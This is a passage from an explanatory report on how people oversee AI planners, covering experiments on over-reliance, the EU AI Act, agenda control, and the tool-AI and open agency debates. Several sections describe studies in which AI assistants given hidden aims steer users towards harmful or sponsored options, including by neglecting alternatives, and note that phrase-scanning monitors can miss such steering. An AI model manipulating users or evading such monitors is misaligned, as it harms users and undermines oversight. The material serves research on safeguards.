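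| Assumptions or no questions | People asked about assumptions changed their rating more often | 0.03 | 0.12 |

If people accepted between 30% and 70% of the faulty plans overall, a V of 0.19 means a gap of 17 to 19 percentage points. That would be a useful improvement from a question that did not make the task feel harder. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test seems to have treated each person's answers on the three faulty plans as independent.

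A more serious limitation is that no group accepted significantly fewer faulty plans than the group with no questions. The experiment therefore shows that asking about assumptions worked better than asking what-if questions, but not that it worked better than asking nothing.

A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. In it, people who were asked about assumptions had 0.45 times the odds of a correct judgement compared with people who were asked no questions (p = 0.002). But it also reverses the raw ranking of the four groups, and it shows people doing better on the faulty plans, whereas in the raw results they did worse.

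The simplest explanation is that Ghosh and colleagues accidentally counted wrong judgements instead of right ones in this analysis. If so, asking about assumptions more than halved the odds of a wrong judgement; otherwise, it made judgements worse. Until they clarify which they counted, it is unclear whether asking these questions is better than not asking them.

Asking both kinds of question did not significantly reduce over-reliance either, and people found it more demanding than the assumptions question alone, but they rated the combination most helpful. Designers who choose prompts by user preference may therefore pick the wrong one.

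In separate interviews, one participant skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they noticed that one step relied on information the source material did not contain. The same question might have helped the pilots who accepted the storm route, which assumed that the forecast was right. Asking what must be true for a step to work is easier than imagining everything that would follow if it failed.

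An AI model wrote the lists of possible assumptions in this experiment. In practice, such a list could omit the most important assumption, so reviewers should write their own answer before they see the list.

### Explanations can increase agreement without improving decisions

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether explanations help people check an AI's advice. They had 228 people screen 48 entries to a competition for health projects. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's advice to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the advice with a written explanation. Two of the five screening criteria called for personal judgement, such as whether an entry was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. The other three were more factual, such as whether a prototype existed.

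The table shows how often people's decisions matched the AI's advice. The first column of figures is for people who could not see it.

| AI's advice | No AI | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on grounds of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The explanation made a significant difference only in the last row, where it increased agreement by about 12 percentage points (p = 0.006). These were the cases where people were least likely to agree with the AI on their own. The explanation swayed experts as much as non-experts.

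Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, but outside judges gave higher quality ratings to the projects chosen by people who saw only its advice. A later version based on 3,002 decisions, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), also finds that explanations increased agreement without improving quality. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which explanations led people to reject more projects that an expert panel would have kept.

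The two versions differ on whether people given advice with explanations did better than people with no AI. The 2025 version reports that they did, while the passage Wright quotes reports an improvement only for people given advice without explanations. In both versions, adding explanations to the advice did not help.

The screeners had a two-and-a-half-minute timer for each entry, which may have encouraged them to accept a fluent argument instead of checking it. In the group with explanations, those who clicked around an entry more often were more likely to overrule a rejection on factual grounds. This could mean that closer reading exposed weak arguments, or that people who already disagreed went looking for support.

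*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the AI's explanations were and similarly found that they did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy over showing the prediction alone. The more persuasive explanations may also have made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, but this result came from an exploratory analysis.

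Explanations that give reasons for and against a plan may work better. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites research on fact-checking in which people relied less on wrong predictions when they saw reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false. When proposing a flight route, the planner could also list the strongest reasons for choosing a different one.

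MIT Solve, which ran the competition, later changed what it asked people to review. Its *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that sorts entries into "pass", "fail" and "to review". Staff decide only the last group. This focuses their attention on uncertain cases, but they never see an entry that the tool confidently but wrongly fails. Checking a random sample of the other two groups would show how often the tool sorts entries wrongly.

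### Judging before or after seeing the plan

Several of the screeners suggested that they should form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment did not test this, but there is some evidence for it from simpler decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried several ways of slowing people down, including having them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people disliked the most effective methods, and the combined result does not show how much answering first mattered.

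Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer helps because it gives the reviewer an independent figure to compare with the AI's. Suppose an AI and a dispatcher each estimate how far a route should stay from a storm, and the AI is typically wrong by 5 miles and the dispatcher by 10. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the two estimates will differ by more than 22 miles only about 5% of the time. A gap larger than that is a good reason to look again.

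If a serious fault makes the AI's figure 30 miles too low, the gap between it and the dispatcher's own estimate will exceed 22 miles about three quarters of the time. But if the dispatcher sees the AI's figure first and moves only a fifth of the way towards the estimate they would have made alone, the average gap shrinks to 6 miles, which is too small to raise an alarm. Even a reviewer who is less accurate than the planner can catch serious faults, as long as they commit to an answer before seeing the planner's.

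The drawback is that a dispatcher who plans every route from scratch before opening the AI's version saves no time. A rough sketch is quicker, and it only needs to record the route's general direction, the minimum distance from the storm and the thing most likely to go wrong. Planning an occasional route in full would also help dispatchers keep their skills.

Judging first does not help if the person and the AI make the same mistake. If both rely on the same forecast, they can agree on a route that is dangerous because the forecast is wrong.

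### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. The degree of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The person overseeing the system must be able to:

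- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Under the EU AI Act, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

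Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations therefore need to check which date now applies to their system.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not require tests with planted faults. It gives the reviewer formal authority, including the right to override the system, but the reviewer's real authority depends on how often they notice that something is wrong. An organisation could give its staff training, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and still have reviewers who miss most bad plans. A measured catch rate would be much better evidence than these measures of the effective oversight the article requires.

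## Limiting the planner's influence over the person's choice

A planner can steer even an attentive reviewer by which plans it offers or omits, how it orders and describes them, and how it argues for them. Some of these influences are much stronger than others, and a safeguard against one often does nothing about another.

### Controlling which plans appear

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the way many American towns set their budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a level of spending, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a fallback fixed by law, which might be last year's budget or nothing. The official wants to spend as much as possible, and so proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

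One person facing one plan is in the same position. Suppose a dispatcher wants a route to pass 50 miles from a storm and considers misses in either direction equally bad. The fallback is the current route, which passes 20 miles away. That is 30 miles closer than the dispatcher wants, so the dispatcher will accept anything up to 80 miles. The planner's objective favours 90, so it does best by proposing 80. If the fallback were at 45 miles, the dispatcher would accept nothing beyond 55.

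| Fallback | Furthest route the dispatcher accepts | Distance from the dispatcher's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | 80 miles | 30 miles |
| 35 miles | 65 miles | 15 miles |
| 45 miles | 55 miles | 5 miles |
| 50 miles | 50 miles | 0 miles |

In every row the dispatcher ends up no better off than with the fallback, despite the planner's skill at finding routes and the dispatcher's freedom to refuse. The outcome is less extreme when the planner's objective is similar to the dispatcher's. For example, with the 20-mile fallback, a planner whose objective favours 60 miles would propose 60, even though the dispatcher would have accepted 80.

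Romer and Rosenthal concluded that "zero-base" reviews, which Congress was considering around that time as a way to cut waste, could instead give some agencies more money, a result they called seemingly perverse. The reviews would have made government programmes justify their whole budget every few years. If most people want to keep a programme, a fallback of zero frightens them, so the agency that controls the proposal could get a larger budget approved than before. Romer and Rosenthal also suggested testing their model in Oregon, where the amount a school district could raise without a vote depended on a figure from 1916. If the model is right, districts with a low figure should spend more today than similar districts with a high one.

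When an AI planner offers a menu or a draft, rejecting everything must be a tolerable option. An airline could have conventional software prepare a safe, unremarkable route before the AI's suggestions appear. In the budget model, the law sets the fallback and the official cannot change it, but an AI planner can make the fallback worse just by being slow. If the AI's route arrives two minutes before the crew must turn, the dispatcher has no time to draw another. A fixed deadline for the planner prevents this if it leaves the dispatcher enough time to prepare an alternative.

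The model assumes the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept. A new planner would not know this about its user, though one that learns from past approvals could estimate it closely. The model also covers only a single vote. A dispatcher who uses the same planner every day might refuse a barely acceptable route today to get better ones later, but this works only if the planner learns from refusals.

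Offering more plans does not necessarily help. If the planner offers routes of 80, 85 and 90 miles, the dispatcher will pick the 80-mile route, so the planner can still steer the choice by selecting which routes to offer. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) similarly concluded that control of the agenda alone can sometimes control what a group decides. A minimum score set in advance limits the damage, and under the assumptions of delegated search it guarantees at least half the best attainable value. Both protections cover only qualities that the person can check.

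AI assistants already have some of this power over shoppers. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) compared people's conversations with AI assistants with their later browsing and searching, and found that assistants can move people towards brands they had not previously engaged with. An assistant can also shape the options earlier, through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) shows that this is possible in a simulation with invented shoppers, though it does not show that any company does it. Even a neutral program that picks the product can go wrong, because it has only the answers to the questions the assistant chose to ask. A flight planner that asked about fuel and arrival time but never about turbulence could have the same effect.

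### Order and description

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) separated the effect of order from the effect of persuasion. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The system secretly marked a random fifth of the results as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

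Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of their answers that were correct, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| Arrangement | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
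| Chat, AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, AI told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, AI told to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting those books first raised the figure by 2 points on the search page, which could be chance, and by 7 points in the chat. Telling the AI to persuade people added another 34 points, winning over nearly half of those who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. Warning people and labelling the books made no statistically significant difference to what they chose.

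The AI models promoted the sponsored books partly by neglecting the others. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and were much more likely to attach caveats to the unsponsored ones. These two tactics predicted successful promotion better than praise did. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Still, it suggests that a reviewer should be as wary of a planner's objections to other plans as of its enthusiasm for one.

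The experiment measured influence rather than harm, since the sponsored books were selected at random and were probably as good as the rest. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar instead of their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the arrangements. In the groups that had faced persuasion, learning about the promotion afterwards lowered that share by about 5 percentage points.

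Defaults can have a larger effect than order had here. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a study of American pension plans in which automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%, even though they could still opt out. A draft that takes effect unless someone changes it is also a default, as is a menu with one plan already ticked. Where the choice matters, the selector should have to actively pick a plan, and if time runs out, the safe fallback should take effect instead of the planner's preferred plan.

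A planner can also add a decoy, an option that makes another look good by being clearly worse than it. Suppose the northern route is quicker and the southern route smoother. A second northern route that is slightly slower and rougher than the first gives nobody a reason to prefer north to south, but in consumer research such additions tend to draw people towards the option that beats the decoy. Software can remove any plan that another plan matches or beats on every listed measure. This also shortens the menu, though it might remove a plan that is better on a measure nobody listed.

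The wording of results also affects people's choices. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath had 400 people look for the best setting of two dials, first alone and then with an AI controlling one of them. Half saw their results as points gained and half as points lost. Some people, particularly those shown losses, trusted the AI too much and got worse results. A menu that describes one route by the fuel it saves and another by the fuel it wastes could mislead a dispatcher even if every figure is correct.

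### Conversations with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant could move people towards options that were bad for them. Each of 233 people worked through three imaginary situations, either financial (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a quarrel with a close friend). Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget and one with a low price but a costly subscription.

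People rated all four options, talked with an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One version of the assistant had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden instruction to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
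| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Financial: found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional: found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract and table give different figures for two of the financial results. The abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim. The table's figures are probably right, because only they reproduce the effect sizes that Sabour and colleagues report. Either way, the hidden aim added at least 26 percentage points.

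Giving the assistant the list of tactics made little difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. An objective that conflicts with the user's may be enough to cause steering, so an organisation cannot rule it out by checking that nobody gave the planner manipulative techniques. User satisfaction cannot rule it out either, because in the emotional situations people found the assistant with a hidden aim as helpful as the neutral one.

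The situations were imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own money. The neutral assistant also moved people to harmful financial options in more than a quarter of cases, which suggests either that the options were hard to tell apart or that it gave some bad advice, so only the difference between the groups measures the effect of the hidden aim.

In a much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversation changes more minds than one-sided written material. They gave 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro or a set of information cards, both favouring one side of a question about public policy, investment or food supplements. The conversations were generally more persuasive than the cards on policy and investment. The results on supplements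 were mixed, and on one measure the cards did better than a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate.

Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. The model used them in 30.3% of its messages when instructed to and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal, but it was about equally persuasive in both cases. Software that scans a planner's messages for manipulative phrases could therefore miss a planner that steers people effectively. The results also varied by country, and India differed most from the other two, so test results from one group of users may not apply to another.

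### Safeguards for each channel

The most direct protection against a planner leaving out plans is a second planner. In the storm example, a second planner that offers the dispatcher a route at 50 miles removes all of the first planner's power. One that also favours 90 miles may change nothing, because neither planner gets a better result by offering less than 80. They would undercut each other only if each had an incentive to get its own plan chosen.

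Planners also need to differ in what they overlook. Suppose each of two planners leaves out the best kind of route 20% of the time. If their omissions are independent, both leave it out only 4% of the time. If half of each planner's omissions come from a shared cause, such as the same weather forecast, both leave it out 11% of the time. Two copies of one model with different instructions are likely to share many such causes.

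The dispatcher can fill some of the remaining gaps by making a rough sketch before opening the menu, if the system then shows a plan for each direction in the sketch or explains why none is possible. The sketch also lets someone check later whether the dispatcher's priorities changed after they read the planner's notes.

However, writing down an initial view only weakly protects people from being swayed in conversation. Everyone in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues rated the options before talking to the assistant, and many still moved to a harmful one. The experiment had no group that skipped the first rating, so rating first may have helped somewhat. Methods that slow people down also do not always reduce over-reliance. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which three such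 methods all failed.

Shuffling the plans takes almost no effort and stops the planner from deciding which plan benefits from being listed first, although people may still favour the first plan. It also helps measure inattention. If 10% of selectors always take the first of three plans and the others choose on merit, selectors will choose the first plan 40% of the time instead of 33%, and about 200 choices are enough to notice the difference. However, shuffling hides the planner's ranking, which may be the best information available when people cannot judge the plans themselves. One compromise is to reveal the ranking after the selector has made a provisional choice.

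Plans should also be shuffled when an AI compares them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models on choices between products and found larger biases than in people. Two of the models were so sensitive to order that customer ratings had little effect on their choices. An AI evaluator should see each pair of plans in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order should count as a tie.

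Steering through descriptions is harder to remove because someone has to describe the plans. A separate system with no information about which plan the planner prefers could write the descriptions, using the same headings and roughly the same length for each. The book experiment offers indirect support for this idea. Far fewer people chose a sponsored book when the chat showed the original descriptions than when the AI could write its own descriptions and argue for the sponsored books. Because the conversation changed along with the descriptions, the experiment does not show how much neutral descriptions would achieve alone.

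A fixed format may limit the planner's influence even when the planner fills it in. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which an AI travel assistant's instructions mentioned sponsorship deals with certain airlines. The assistant had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table.

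This test had no human users, and the assistant's instructions included both flights from the start. A table cannot show a flight that the assistant never mentions. In another part of the study, the ten models promoted high-interest payday lenders to a person in financial trouble in 96% of trials. A comparison of payday lenders would not have pointed that person to another kind of help.

Another separate system can watch the conversation for signs of manipulation and warn the user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one and tested it with 150 people planning a trip and preparing a work presentation. Without it, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When the system also made people write a response, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from having no warnings. Briefing people in advance had no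 significant effect either.

In all the groups, people rarely flagged manipulation themselves, and 80% never did. The warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. More than half the steering still worked, so for important decisions it would be safer to stop the planner from arguing and let people question a system with no stake in the answer.

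A simulator lets people test a plan instead of relying on the planner's account of what will happen. The simulator should be outside the planner's control and should run each plan under several conditions, including ones where the forecast is wrong. This would probably have exposed the problem with the eastern route that four of the pilots accepted. But searching through many plans also turns up more plans with hidden faults, as it does with a long menu. If one plan in 1,000 looks good only because of an error in the simulator, a planner that tries 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one such plan. Running the final check on a second simulator, which the planner never uses in its search, reduces this risk.

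### The dispute over tool AI

All these safeguards assume that someone can eventually tell a good plan from a bad one. In 2012, a dispute arose over whether people could safely take plans from an AI far more capable than themselves. It began when Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, a charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend a research institute concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent.

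Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it only scores them and displays the best one, and he can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. He described a tool and an agent as programs that share a first step, calculating which action would maximise some quantity given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives.

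Neither of the tool's steps involves maximising anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive the user. It could misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but that would be an ordinary mistake. He also thought almost all software already worked this way or easily could. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some instead of gathering it itself. His view rested on a general belief that complex plans usually fail without feedback. A tool lets people test its advice in small steps, whereas a powerful agent might have to be right the first time.

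Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the summary step was much harder than it sounded. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the true answer is a search through billions of positions. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence that will make a protein to cure cancer, nobody may be able to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. The user would have to trust such answers without being able to check them.

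If the remedy is to require plans that the user can understand, the program has to predict how the user will react to each explanation and choose between explanations on that basis, so it is now optimising its effect on a person. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system only displays text saying that the disease is incurable and death is certain. The patient gives up and dies, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that "Just make suggestions" is "just more English" until someone turns it into a precise specification.

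*Tools versus agents* argues that the ability to summarise plans is nearly the whole problem. If summaries are judged by whether people would later agree they were good, a terrible plan with a pleasant summary could rank highest, as could a plan that changes people's minds until they agree.

The best defence of Karnofsky's position is that a tool's reports don't have to be worded for their effect on the reader. Google Maps reports distance and time in the same format for every route, whatever the driver is likely to think of them. If fixed rules produce the report and nothing in the search or the training rewards approval, nothing pushes the program towards misleading summaries. An engineer can check whether a system meets these conditions. Many current systems would not, because developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers.

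A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that a fixed report covers only what its designers thought to include. Distance and time are nearly enough for judging a drive across town, but the serious danger in a plan to reorganise a hospital or develop a drug may be something the report has no heading for, and even an accurate report would leave the user unaware of it. That danger comes from the first step, the choice of plan, so it exists whether a person or a program carries the plan out.

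The two sides are therefore partly talking about different plans. Karnofsky's case is strong when people can check a plan's predictions or try the plan on a small scale first. When they can do neither, their approval adds little, and Yudkowsky's case is strong.

Karnofsky's expectation that AI would mostly remain a tool has not held up well. Yudkowsky pointed out that much software, from engine controls to automated trading, already acted without human approval because human advice was too slow or too expensive. AI agents now write and run code in the same way, and many experienced users let them work without approving each action. This means that people will often give up any safety a tool provides to gain speed, though it isn't evidence about whether tools are safer.

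### The open agency model

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposes an arrangement that does not depend on trusting any single planner. He begins from the observation that language models produce many different outputs on request, and that users throw most of them away. Planning could work the same way, with the roles divided as follows:

1. People state a goal, a budget and other limits.
2. Several different AI systems generate plans.
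3. Other systems, independent of the first, criticise and compare the plans and help people to choose.
4. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with its own task, budget and schedule.
5. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

The model divides roles among systems without limiting their ability, so each can be as capable as its developers can make it. A planner that tried to steer the choice would face rival proposals and critics with no stake in its plan. Other systems would carry out the plan, so it has to be explicit enough for them to follow, which makes it easier to inspect than a plan that exists only inside one agent. Drexler suggests that a poor explanation should itself be a reason to reject a plan. He has in mind large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepts that a single agent may be better for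 narrow, fast tasks like driving.

Critics doubt that dividing the roles removes the danger, because a system able to plan a difficult project must also understand the world well enough to plan around its overseers. The planner itself may therefore pose the original problem. Commenters on Drexler's post also objected that the whole organisation could drift towards bad aims, such as ever larger budgets, even if each part behaves well. They added that it might be too slow to compete with a single agent, and one supporter guessed that it would take 10 to 20 times as much computing.

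Drexler's best reply to the first objection is that the parts of his model need not all be trustworthy, as long as they fail in different ways, so that one catches what another misses. How well that works depends on how independent they are. Suppose each critic catches 60% of bad plans. Three independent critics would together catch 94%. But if 30% of bad plans have faults that none of the critics can see, three critics catch only about 70%, and adding more hardly helps. More critics also reject more good plans. If each wrongly rejects 10% of good plans and any one can veto, three independent critics together reject 27%.

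It is hard to make AI critics independent of each other when a few companies train most of the leading models on similar data. An organisation can measure their independence by planting faults in plans and checking whether the critics miss the same ones. It can also include other kinds of critic, such as a simulator, a set of fixed rules or a person who has not read the planner's arguments.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad, outlines a more ambitious version that relies on proof. According to a summary in *Gaia Network*, the scheme would use advanced AI to build a detailed simulation of the world, then verify mathematically that a system avoids catastrophe within it. In 2024 davidad wrote that his later programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely replaced this draft. It would be much harder to persuade people to disregard a proof than a critic's opinion. But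 the proof would apply only to the simulated world, so people would still have to judge whether the simulation included everything that could go wrong.
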